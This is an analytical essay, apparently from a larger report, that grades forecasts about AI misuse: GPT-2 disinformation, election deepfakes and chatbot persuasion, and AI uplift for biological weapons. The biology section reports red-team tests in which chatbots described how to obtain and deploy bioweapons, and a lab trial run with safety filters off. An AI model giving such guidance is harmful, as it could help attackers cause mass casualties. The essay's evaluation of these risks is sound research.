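Researchers at Cornell University tested whether people believed GPT-2's articles. In one group, 72 per cent judged them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen which GPT-2 samples to show, to imitate a disinformation team, so the 72 per cent figure applies only to hand-picked articles.

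Cornell researchers later compared the credibility of three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said the small difference between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model. The scores also suggest that the August release of the 774-million version had already given the public most of the credibility GPT-2 could add to propaganda.

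In *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, Kreps, McCain and Brundage (2020) found that people were largely unable to tell AI text from human text, but that reading the AI text barely changed their views on policy. According to Brookings, readers could spot errors of grammar or fact in an AI-written story and still conclude that it was authentic. These results support the warning about misleading news articles insofar as readers believed the articles were real, but they give little reason to expect that such articles would change many minds.

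OpenAI's own detector identified about 95 per cent of the full model's output, but the company had said in August that a working system would probably need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accuracy. When synthetic text is rare, even a low error rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are synthetic, and a detector classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It catches 9,500 synthetic posts but also flags 49,500 written by people, so only 16 per cent of the flagged posts are synthetic. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, 91 per cent would be. OpenAI also found text from larger models harder to detect, and expected this trend to continue.

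Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 (trained it further on selected texts) for four extremist ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The resulting models could write propaganda for each. Automated detectors were not very accurate on this text, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The researchers showed that extremists could use GPT-2 in this way, but did not find any doing so.

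When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported seeing some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no instances of misuse. It thought misuse would be more likely if such models became more reliable and coherent.

### Was the precaution reasonable?

Critics objected from the first week. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the AI software library Keras, called the decision fear-mongering and a publicity stunt. It added that outside researchers could not fully verify OpenAI's results without the model. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard of the research group fast.ai did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model, but he set out a case for release because he thought that side had received little careful thought.

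Gokaslan and Cohen's group made the critics' best argument, which was that withholding the model would do little to stop misuse and might hinder defence. They reasoned that if two students could copy the model, many others could too, and that models like GPT-2 were the best available tools for recognising synthetic text. The point about defence is weaker than it looks, because in May OpenAI had published about 250,000 samples for each model size and setting, including the sizes it was withholding. Researchers could train detectors on those samples without having the model.

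On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that earlier tools for faking media, such as Photoshop, were a poor comparison because faking had never been so easy and people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought that delaying the release was of little use because others could replicate the model so easily, but that it might set a useful precedent.

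OpenAI gets a mixed result for evidence on the reasonableness checklist. It had published samples and had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write product reviews with a chosen star rating, which is close to demonstrating fake reviews. It had much less evidence for its other fears. In the retrospective *Import AI 375*, OpenAI's former policy director concedes that no experiment backed up the warning about impersonation (Clark, 2024).

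OpenAI does better on alternatives, since it released a small model immediately and later gave partners access to larger ones. On expiry, it promised in February only to discuss the strategy again in six months. In August it was more specific and said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version changed its mind.

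OpenAI's record on updating its views is harder to judge. It said the August studies had made it more cautious and the November ones more willing to release, but it published a larger model both times, and no study seems to have slowed the release.

OpenAI's initial decision to delay the full release of GPT-2 was reasonable on the evidence of the time, but the last two months of the delay are hard to defend as protection against misuse. In February, nobody outside OpenAI had published a comparable model, and a few months without GPT-2 held other researchers back fairly little, so even a modest chance of preventing misuse could justify waiting. By September, anyone could download a full-size copy, and the delay could prevent almost nothing. OpenAI practically acknowledged this in November, when it wrote that others had by then released larger models and that it had kept to its schedule to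 give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

### Misuse of GPT-2, and of what came after it

OpenAI's post gave no dates for the harms it warned about, so anyone scoring it has to choose a deadline. Clark recalls that the company had seen the harms as imminent, so February 2021, two years after the post, is a fair deadline for widespread misuse of GPT-2 itself.

The misuse OpenAI warned about did not happen. OpenAI had found no instances by November 2019, and Clark writes that the misuses on its list mostly came about much later, with much better systems. A few spammers may have used GPT-2 unnoticed, but widespread use would probably have left traces. The delay in releasing the full model can't explain the absence, because the model was freely available for the last 15 months of the period. GPT-2 was probably too clumsy to be useful to criminals.

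Clark explains that he and his colleagues had asked what an "evil OpenAI" would do with the technology, but hardly any organisation had OpenAI's skills. Misuse spread once products such as ChatGPT made text generators easy for anyone to use.

By 2025 the broader prediction, that people would misuse synthetic text at scale, had come true for spam. The security company Barracuda, working with researchers at Columbia University, estimated that AI had written 51 per cent of the spam it detected in April 2025. The estimate was 14 per cent for targeted messages in which criminals impersonate a colleague or supplier. Both figures are approximate because they come from automated detection, but only a large error in the first would change the verdict.

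The evidence on propaganda and fake reviews is thinner. Morgan Wack and colleagues reported in 2025 that a Russian-linked news site published more articles after it began using AI, and that readers found them as persuasive as before. This shows that propagandists find the technology useful, but one site can't show how much propaganda is now written with AI. An American ban on fake reviews that took effect in October 2024 covers those written by AI, which is evidence that regulators are concerned but little evidence of how common such reviews are.

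OpenAI did not foresee what Clark considers the most disruptive use, which is low-grade text that people publish to make money, often with no malicious aim. Software maintainers have had a similar nuisance. The Decoder quotes Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, as saying that his team used to receive AI-written security reports, many of them obviously wrong. He found them "kind of funny" and not very worrying. In 2024, Clark judged that the misuse had so far been less significant than OpenAI expected.

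Clark co-wrote the 2019 post, so he was grading his own forecast. His statement that everything on the list "absolutely" happened therefore needs outside support. That support is good for spam but patchy for the rest. His admissions about timing and severity are more credible because they count against him.

### Did the delay help others prepare?

OpenAI said in February that its strategy would give the AI community more time to discuss the implications of such models. That discussion took place, and the partner studies contributed some facts to it. MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI thought both the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating.

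However, Clark suspects the delay also backfired. He thinks several groups built and published models comparable to GPT-2 partly to prove OpenAI wrong, and that there would have been fewer such models if OpenAI had released GPT-2 without delay. He has no way to test this, and some of those groups would surely have built their models anyway.

Staged release did not become common practice. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some people still recommended it. The paper also reports that Stability AI tried a version of it in 2022 with its image generator Stable Diffusion, but the model leaked 12 days after the company first offered hosted access. According to The Decoder, most companies instead tested their models and added safeguards before releasing them. The delay to GPT-2 allowed some useful research, but there is little sign that it left the public better prepared for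 the spam of 2025.

### How much credit an early warning deserves

A forecaster can be right that a harm will happen but expect it years too early. Scoring the same claim at two deadlines can separate the judgement about whether it will happen from the judgement about when. Suppose three people in 2019 had each estimated the chance that spammers would use AI-written text at scale by February 2021 and by February 2026, and that spammers started doing so between those dates.

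| Forecaster (invented figures) | By 2021 | By 2026 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmed | 60% | 90% | 0.19 |
| Sceptical | 5% | 30% | 0.25 |
| Patient | 10% | 80% | 0.03 |

The patient forecaster easily beats the other two, and the alarmed forecaster narrowly beats the sceptic. But if the alarmed forecaster had given 80 per cent for 2021, their score would have been 0.33, worse than the sceptic's, even though they were eventually right. OpenAI stated no probabilities, so nobody can say which of the three it most resembled. Its published wording was cautious, but Clark's recollection that the harms seemed imminent puts it nearer the alarmed forecaster.

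Credit should also depend on whether acting on the warning would have helped. An email company that built a filter for GPT-2's text in 2019 would have gained little, because the spam came from later models whose text was harder to detect. Attempts to keep the technology scarce would also have achieved little. Clark estimates that training a model like GPT-2 cost at most $100,000 in 2019 and no more than $500 five years later, and Willison put the 2024 cost at around $20.

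OpenAI also recommended in its post that governments track the abilities and social effects of AI more systematically, and Clark still supports this. A government that had started in 2019 would have had several years of data before AI-written spam became common. An early warning is most useful when it leads to preparations, such as monitoring, that help whenever the harm arrives.

OpenAI therefore deserves some credit for naming the kind of harm, especially as many people at the time thought the company was overreacting to a model too weak to do much damage. It deserves no credit for the timing, and the warning's early failure should still count against it even though the harm came later.

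### GPT-2 as a precedent in 2026

Commentators discussed the GPT-2 warning again in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Parmy Olson's argument that nothing happened after GPT-2's release is correct for GPT-2 itself but leaves out the misuse of its successors.

The Decoder contrasted the GPT-2 warning with Anthropic's. In 2019 OpenAI had samples of passable text and a list of worries, while Anthropic described specific software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The article quotes Simon Willison, who said that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz, but that he expected Anthropic's caution was justified.

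The strongest link between the two cases is that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all signed the 2019 post and later helped found Anthropic. Their earlier misjudgement is a fair reason to ask them for better evidence on how soon a harm will arrive, but it is very little help in judging whether Mythos can break into computers.

The table grades the three propositions from 2019.

| Proposition | Deadline | Did OpenAI assert it? | Grade | Main reason |
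|---|---|---|---|---|
| People will widely misuse GPT-2 itself | February 2021 | Only as a possibility | Not borne out | No sign of widespread misuse, even after the full release |
| People will misuse synthetic text of this kind at scale | October 2026 | Only as a possibility, without a date | Borne out | AI wrote about half of the spam in one large 2025 sample, though with far better models |
| Delay will help others prepare | November 2019 | Yes, in the form of more time for discussion | Partly borne out | Useful studies appeared, but so did a full-size public copy within about six months |

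## Warnings about AI and the 2024 elections

Sam Altman warned about the 2024 elections on 16 May 2023, when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Senator Josh Hawley asked whether to worry that companies, campaigns or foreign actors would use language models to predict public opinion and then influence voters. Altman replied that this was "one of my areas of greatest concern" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023). He was worried about the models' general ability to manipulate and persuade, including through one-on-one "interactive disinformation", given that an election was due the next year and the models were improving. But he expected people to adapt quickly, as they had to Photoshop, although he said this would be "like that, but on steroids".

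In August 2023, Altman posted that personalised one-to-one persuasion, combined with high-quality generated media, was "going to be a powerful force". OpenAI was less sure in January 2024, when it said it was still working to understand "how effective our tools might be for personalized persuasion". Until it knew more, it banned people from using its tools to build campaigning applications.

Twenty technology companies signed an election accord at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February 2024. Baker McKenzie's *Global* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft among them. The accord said that deceptive AI content "can deceive the public in ways that jeopardize the integrity of electoral processes" (quoted in OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections*, 2024). Microsoft wrote in *Meeting the moment* (2024) that AI was enabling "bad actors to deceive voters"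 with realistic deepfakes, AI-made images, audio or video that imitate real people. The accord targeted fake video, audio and images, so it did not address Altman's main worry, persuasion in conversation.

Others made stronger claims, which don't belong in the developers' record. At the same Senate hearing, Gary Marcus said that AI systems "can and will create persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before", and that outsiders would use them to affect American elections. Marcus has often accused AI companies of hype, but his forecast about elections was firmer than Altman's. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world.

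The developers' statements can be split into four claims about what would happen by the end of 2024: deceptive AI content would appear, it would spread widely, it would change votes or results, and personalised persuasion by chatbots would work. No developer predicted that deepfakes would decide an election, so the grade for that popular version of the warning does not count towards the developers' records.

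A fair threshold for "spread widely" is that AI items make up at least a quarter of the election falsehoods that fact-checkers record. If they fall short of that but at least ten separate items go viral, the warning is "partly borne out". Both numbers are arbitrary, and anyone who sets them now already knows the counts.

### How much deceptive content appeared

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections around the world, using a database kept by the magazine WIRED. They report in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* that they found no intent to deceive in 39 of the cases. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four other cases were financial scams, and the remaining 35 were attempts at political deception. Kapoor and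 Narayanan also estimated that making each deceptive item without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a video editor, would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars.

The database contains only cases that somebody noticed and reported. A similar list by the German Marshall Fund, which starts in September 2023, has 133 entries. Kapoor and Narayanan had also predicted that AI would not cause a wave of misinformation, so they were partly evaluating their own forecast. The cost of making one fake by hand is a poor guide to the cost of making ten thousand different ones, the task AI should help with most.

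Four other organisations published counts. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, counted AI-made items that went viral. The News Literacy Project, an American education nonprofit, catalogued falsehoods about the US election. Meta and OpenAI reported on the use of their own products.

| Source | What it counted | Result | What it could not observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Turing Institute | Viral AI items in the British, French and European Parliament elections | 27 | Items that spread through private messages |
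| News Literacy Project | Known falsehoods about the US election | About 6% involved AI | Fakes that nobody recognised, and their effect on voters |
| Meta | Misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections | Less than 1% was AI content about politics or social issues | Encrypted WhatsApp messages and posts that no fact-checker reviewed |
| OpenAI | Covert operations it caught using its models | More than 20 by October 2024, with no sign that AI had helped them build viral audiences | Operations it missed, and those using other companies' models |

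Meta and OpenAI both had an interest in reporting little harm, but the two independent counts also showed that AI played a small part. Unrecognised fakes are unlikely to change this. For AI to account for half of the falsehoods in the News Literacy Project's catalogue, the project would have had to miss the use of AI in about seven of every eight AI-made items it listed. However, the catalogue would not include a fake so convincing that nobody recorded it as false.

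None of these counts measured whether fakes changed votes. To measure that, researchers would have to compare similar voters who did and did not see a particular fake, which is difficult because the people who spread fakes don't choose their audience at random.

### New Hampshire, Slovakia and Romania

In January 2024 some voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's Democratic primary. Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate, but the call may still have kept some voters at home. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the call could work only on people who believed the president was phoning them, and that a human impersonator could have recorded it. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant responsible, $6 million. Kramer said he had wanted to alert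 people to the dangers of AI, so warnings about deepfakes may have helped to produce one of the best-known examples.

Slovakia is a more serious case because the fake appeared too close to a national election for an effective reply. Two days before the vote in September 2023, an apparently AI-generated recording circulated in which Michal Šimečka, the leader of one of the two main parties, seemed to discuss rigging the result. Slovakia restricts campaigning and election coverage just before a vote, which made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka's party lost by about five percentage points. Nobody knows how many voters heard the recording or changed their minds because of it, but five points would be a very large effect for one recording.

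Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the country's presidential election in December 2024, after Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in earlier polls, won the first round in November. Its reasons included the undisclosed use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign. The intelligence documents that the government released mostly described coordinated TikTok accounts and undeclared payments to influencers, and gave little evidence that AI-made content had won him votes. Although the case is a strong example of suspected online manipulation, it is therefore a weak example of what the developers had warned about.

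### Why the visible effect was small

One explanation is that countermeasures worked. Late in the American campaign, Google and OpenAI restricted what their chatbots would say about the election, and OpenAI said it had refused about 250,000 requests for images of candidates in the month before the vote. Many of those users may have been joking, and the rest could have tried another tool. The Munich accord was also weak. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) reported that companies promised only "reasonable precautions". A quiet outcome alone doesn't show whether the protection was good or the danger was small. But dozens of fakes did circulate, with little visible effect, so blocking more of the same kind probably made little difference.

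Kapoor and Narayanan prefer an explanation based on demand. People tend to accept false stories that fit what they already believe, so extra fakes compete for the attention of the same partisans and convert few opponents. They think this applies best to close races in polarised countries, where voters already hear plenty from both sides. The explanation is plausible for stories about candidates but less convincing for false information about how or when to vote, which can mislead people whatever their politics.

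They also argue that older methods of spreading misinformation were good enough. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the News Literacy Project found "cheap fakes", made without AI, seven times as often as AI content. One editor cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. If this explanation is right, misinformation may still have done harm in 2024, but AI added little to that harm.

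The developers may also have been right about the technology but too early. In that case, the effects should grow as models improve and campaigns learn to use them. The American midterm elections of November 2026 and experiments on persuasion provide some evidence on this.

### Chatbots that argue for a candidate

Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested Altman's worry almost directly. About two months before the 2024 presidential election, they had about 2,300 Americans talk to a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference between the candidates on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, roughly four times the effect of political adverts in earlier elections. The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely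 Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In later experiments in Canada and Poland, chatbots moved opposing voters by about ten points.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) examines what makes chatbots persuasive, using conversations between 19 models and nearly 77,000 people in Britain about 707 political issues. Training a model to persuade, or telling it to pack its answers with information, made it considerably more persuasive but often less accurate. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one percentage point to the persuasive effect. Altman was therefore right that conversation is powerful, but he probably overestimated the effect of personalisation.

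These results differ sharply from those of the study of GPT-2's articles, which barely changed readers' views. They also count against the simplest version of the explanation that the warnings were premature, because chatbots could already change some voters' preferences before the 2024 election. Participants in an experiment agree to have a political conversation with a chatbot, but most voters never start one, so the chatbots lacked an audience.

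Even in 2026, few Americans asked chatbots about elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reported that 8 per cent of American adults had used a chatbot for information about that year's elections, and that 40 per cent of this group, or about 3 per cent of adults, had sought suggestions on how to vote. If a chatbot supporting one candidate talked to all of that 3 per cent and persuaded 2 in every 100 of them to switch from the opponent, the gap between the candidates would change by only about 0.1 percentage points. If it talked to half of all voters and persuaded them at the same rate, the gap would change by two points, which is enough to decide many elections.

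*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research in which users asked chatbots for political facts much more often than for judgements. In a separate test, answers about how, when and where to vote were generally 92 to 95 per cent accurate, but less accurate in Spanish. A wrong polling date could cause someone to miss the vote, but that is a different danger from the manipulation Altman described.

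### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns used far more AI in 2026 than in 2024. CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway* (2026) puts spending on AI-made adverts at about $50,000 for the 2024 elections and $187 million for the 2026 midterms. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) had counted 164 such adverts by early September, and the final number was close to 300. But adverts identified as AI-made accounted for less than 3 per cent of all spending on political adverts, which had passed $7 billion by late October, according to Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026).

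Some of these adverts were deceptive in the sense the developers meant. IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026) describes a Republican video in which James Talarico, a Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, appears to say things he never said. Only 27 per cent of the AI adverts counted by mid-October carried a disclaimer. The project thought its total was almost certainly too low.

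The increase weakens the argument that AI offers no advantage over older methods. One maker of campaign adverts told The New York Times that a scene which once cost about $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate. The argument still holds for crude fakes, which were already cheap to make without AI.

It is not known whether the adverts changed votes. KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of the spending supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists from both parties thought the adverts had made little difference, and one suggested that many were too absurd to persuade anyone. These opinions can't establish what effect the adverts had, and the president's party usually loses ground in midterms anyway. Judging the adverts by a single race could also mislead, as Ken Paxton's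 results show. He won the Republican primary for the Texas Senate seat after an AI advert supporting him mocked his rival. His campaign and supporters then made several deepfakes of Talarico, who beat him.

The midterms are also a partial test of countermeasures, because the safeguards still had large gaps. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Chatbots consistently rejected election conspiracy theories, but most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even their own. If safeguards were the main thing that prevented a large effect in 2024, one would expect a clearer effect in 2026, when undisclosed AI adverts ran openly.

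Foreign interference seemed minimal, although CNA notes that some may remain unknown. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them. This counts against Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that AI makes misinformation cheaper to produce but not to distribute, because the operatives used convincing text and false identities to reach real outlets' readers.

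Experts told CNA that the greater harm may be to public trust, which the Munich accord had also promised to protect. According to KPBS, 61 per cent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected the midterms. That figure measures concern rather than the deepfakes' actual influence, and it doesn't show how much of the concern came from the fakes and how much from years of warnings about them.

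The midterms therefore support the warning about supply but provide no good evidence that the effect on votes is growing. One Republican strategist expects AI adverts to be indistinguishable from ordinary ones by 2028 and to target people based on their online behaviour. If such adverts sway an election in 2028, the developers will deserve some credit for identifying the danger but, as with GPT-2, none for predicting when it would arrive.

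The precautions of 2024 are easier to defend than the more confident predictions. When the companies signed the accord, they already had the recordings from Slovakia and New Hampshire as evidence, and their promises required little of them. OpenAI's ban on campaigning applications was also reasonable, because the company admitted that it did not know how persuasive its models were, and the experiments later showed that they could be persuasive.

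| Proposition, due by the end of 2024 | Did developers assert it? | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive AI content about elections appears | Yes | Borne out | One database has 35 political cases, though the accord's signatories already knew of examples |
| It spreads widely | Only by implication | Partly borne out | 27 items went viral in Europe, but AI accounted for only about 6% of recorded falsehoods in the US |
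| It changes some votes | Only as a possibility | Cannot be graded | Nobody measured the effect of real fakes on votes |
| It decides a national election | No | Not borne out | The evidence from Slovakia and Romania does not show that AI content was decisive |
| Personalised persuasion by chatbots works | Yes, by Altman in August 2023 | Partly borne out | Conversation changed preferences in experiments, but personalisation added little |
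| Someone uses chatbots to persuade voters on a large scale | Only as a concern | Not borne out | No sign of it in 2024, and few voters consulted chatbots even in 2026 |

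## Warnings that AI would help people make biological weapons

Dario Amodei warned the US Senate that AI might soon fill in all the missing pieces in making a biological weapon. The deadline for this warning was 25 July 2026. The four propositions drawn from it are about what the models can do, the range of people they enable, whether outsiders can access them, and whether they are used in an attack.

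AI greatly helps beginners answer written questions about biology, but in the largest laboratory trial it did not help more of them finish the work.

### What the models know

Virologists spend much of their time working out why an experiment has failed. The Virology Capabilities Test measures this skill with hard practical questions. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 per cent of expert virologists in early 2025 on such questions in the experts' own specialties.

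A model's own score doesn't show how much it would help a beginner, who may not know what to ask or which answers to trust. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models helped 57 people with little or no experience of complex laboratory biology. The researchers, mostly from the company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave participants problems from eight collections and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. For each task, a participant could use either several leading models or only the internet.

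Beginners' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to about 17 per cent with it, making it roughly three and a half times as high. The study's headline figure, that AI made beginners 4.16 times as accurate, is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' ratios of right to wrong answers rather than their accuracy.

On the virology test, beginners with AI scored 28 per cent. Without AI, beginners scored 5 per cent and experts 22 per cent, though the comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Beginners with AI also struggled to recognise bad answers, and were right only about 45 per cent of the time when they said they were completely certain.

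AI made no clear difference on one long virology task. The researchers suspect this was because they had given every participant the key scientific paper. If so, some of AI's advantage on other tasks may have come from finding the right source.

None of this settles whether proposition 1 is true, because it requires correct guidance on every step. A model that was right 90 per cent of the time on each of ten independent steps would get all ten right only about 35 per cent of the time.

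*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) comes closer to testing a whole procedure. In this paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey report that three models from 2024 gave accurate instructions for a demanding test case. They conclude that models can already guide motivated users to develop biological weapons. But their evidence comes from conversations with the models, not laboratory work, and the test case covers only some of the steps needed for an attack.

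Other experts have seen chatbots describe more of the steps needed for a biological attack. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes transcripts in which chatbots explained how to obtain material, make a weapon and use it in public. In the summer of 2025, one chatbot told David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, how to plan a massacre. An AI company had hired him to test the product before release. Relman is well qualified to recognise a dangerous answer, but a few transcripts can't show how often a model gets every step right.

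In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reports that Anthropic believes its 2025 tests showed its older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research. That assessment is hard to reconcile with Brent and McKelvey's more alarming conclusion about models from 2024, one of which was Anthropic's. Anthropic considers its 2026 models more capable.

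Proposition 1 is therefore partly borne out. By July 2026, models could give good guidance on much of the work, but there is no public evidence that any model got every step right. A stricter grader could reasonably answer "cannot be graded", because no published test scored a model on a specialist's full list of steps.

### Beginners in the laboratory

Testing Proposition 2 requires a trial in which people do the laboratory work themselves. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports one conducted for the research nonprofit Active Site between June and August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks using low-risk materials. Three of the tasks formed the core of the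 work needed to build a virus.

The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The filters that normally block dangerous answers were switched off. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them. While the trial was running, OpenAI warned that its new ChatGPT Agent could help novices create biological threats (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*).

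Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the rates they observed, it had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

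The headline result can settle little. Using the base rate that best fits each hypothesis, the nine successes are about 2.6 times as probable if AI has no effect as if it doubles the success rate, and about seven times as probable as if it triples the rate. Someone who initially thought "no effect" and "doubling" equally likely should still give doubling a 28 per cent chance.

The secondary outcomes were more favourable to AI. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that the group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, by between 3 and 14 percentage points, and 2 points worse on the other. The largest gap was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 69 per cent succeeded with AI and 55 per cent without it. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

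That gap just missed the usual standard for ruling out chance. It met the standard among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (80 against 63 per cent), but the researchers ran similar comparisons for other tasks, which made it more likely that at least one would meet the standard by luck. When they divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group was ahead on 21. Someone who is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next, so these 21 results are not independent.

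Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that combined all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by about 1.3, with a range from 0.7 to 2.4. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 7 per cent probability that AI at least doubled the chance of completing them.

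The criterion for proposition 2 was a doubling, by a margin too large to be explained by chance. The grade for mid-2025 models is "not borne out", based more on the combined estimate than on the headline result. The grade would be firmer if the criterion were a tripling, because the chance of an effect that large is below 1 per cent. If the criterion were an increase of one and a half times, the question would remain open, because the chance of an effect that large is about 30 per cent.

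The criterion for "partly borne out" accepts an improvement on only some of the tasks but doesn't say whether chance must be ruled out there too. A lenient grader could therefore award "partly borne out" based on the cell culture result. Requiring that chance be ruled out under both criteria seems fairer, and no single task met that standard in the main analysis.

The trial finished one month after the two-year mark of Amodei's warning and 11 months before the three-year mark, so it tests the two-year version well but the three-year version poorly. According to METR's account, which comes from one of the trial's senior authors, companies launched four new frontier models during the trial. The account recommends running such trials every six months. Grading the warning for July 2026 would require a trial with models from 2026.

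Earlier laboratory studies were mostly very small or short. In a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a biology task with either an AI model or the internet alone. The AI group did slightly better, but in a group of ten, one person's unusually good performance could produce the difference.

### How much reassurance the trial gives

The result surprised most specialists and forecasters, and METR reports that several people lowered their estimates of the risk. The report's author thinks the trial suggests that models of that time were less dangerous than most experts had inferred from written tests. A common explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can explain how to handle a delicate sample, but the user still needs practice to do it.

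Brent and McKelvey, who published seven weeks before the trial's results appeared, think safety assessments rely too much on this barrier. They argue that words can convey what a motivated person needs, citing past attempts to write down laboratory procedures in full and a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb.

The bomb-maker's case is weaker evidence than it seems. People remember him because he succeeded, and judging how unusual he was would require a count of those who tried something similar and failed. He also worked with chemistry, which, unlike some biological work, doesn't require keeping cells alive for weeks.

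However, the trial supports part of their argument. The researchers had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners because it seemed to depend on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the participants without AI managed it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, so video can apparently teach some of the skills that text can't.

Bad advice from the models was another obstacle. Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently incorrect, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Hong and colleagues had noticed the same problem in one of the core tasks, where models often recommended the wrong materials. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture, and the AI group's belief that AI was helping them fell over the eight weeks.

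Brent and McKelvey may therefore be right that tacit knowledge is overrated, but wrong that the models were already good enough to guide a beginner. How long the trial's result stays reassuring depends on whether the main problem was the participants' poor manual skills or the models' wrong answers. Better models would make up for poor manual skills only slowly, but the next generation might eliminate many of the wrong answers.

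The participants also differed from real attackers in some ways that made them less likely to succeed and in others that made them more likely to. They were paid by the hour, could not study outside the sessions and could not ask anyone for help, whereas an attacker might work obsessively for years. But they had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. An attacker would have to set up the laboratory, get the materials and combine the tasks without attracting attention.

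People with some training who lack one or two skills may be a greater worry than beginners, and Amodei's warning about a wider range of actors includes them. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had people with graduate degrees in its biological programme. Such people can ask better questions and spot wrong answers, so AI may help them sooner than it helps beginners. METR's author thinks trials with experts are feasible but considerably harder, partly because experts are difficult to recruit.

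### Asking, trying and succeeding

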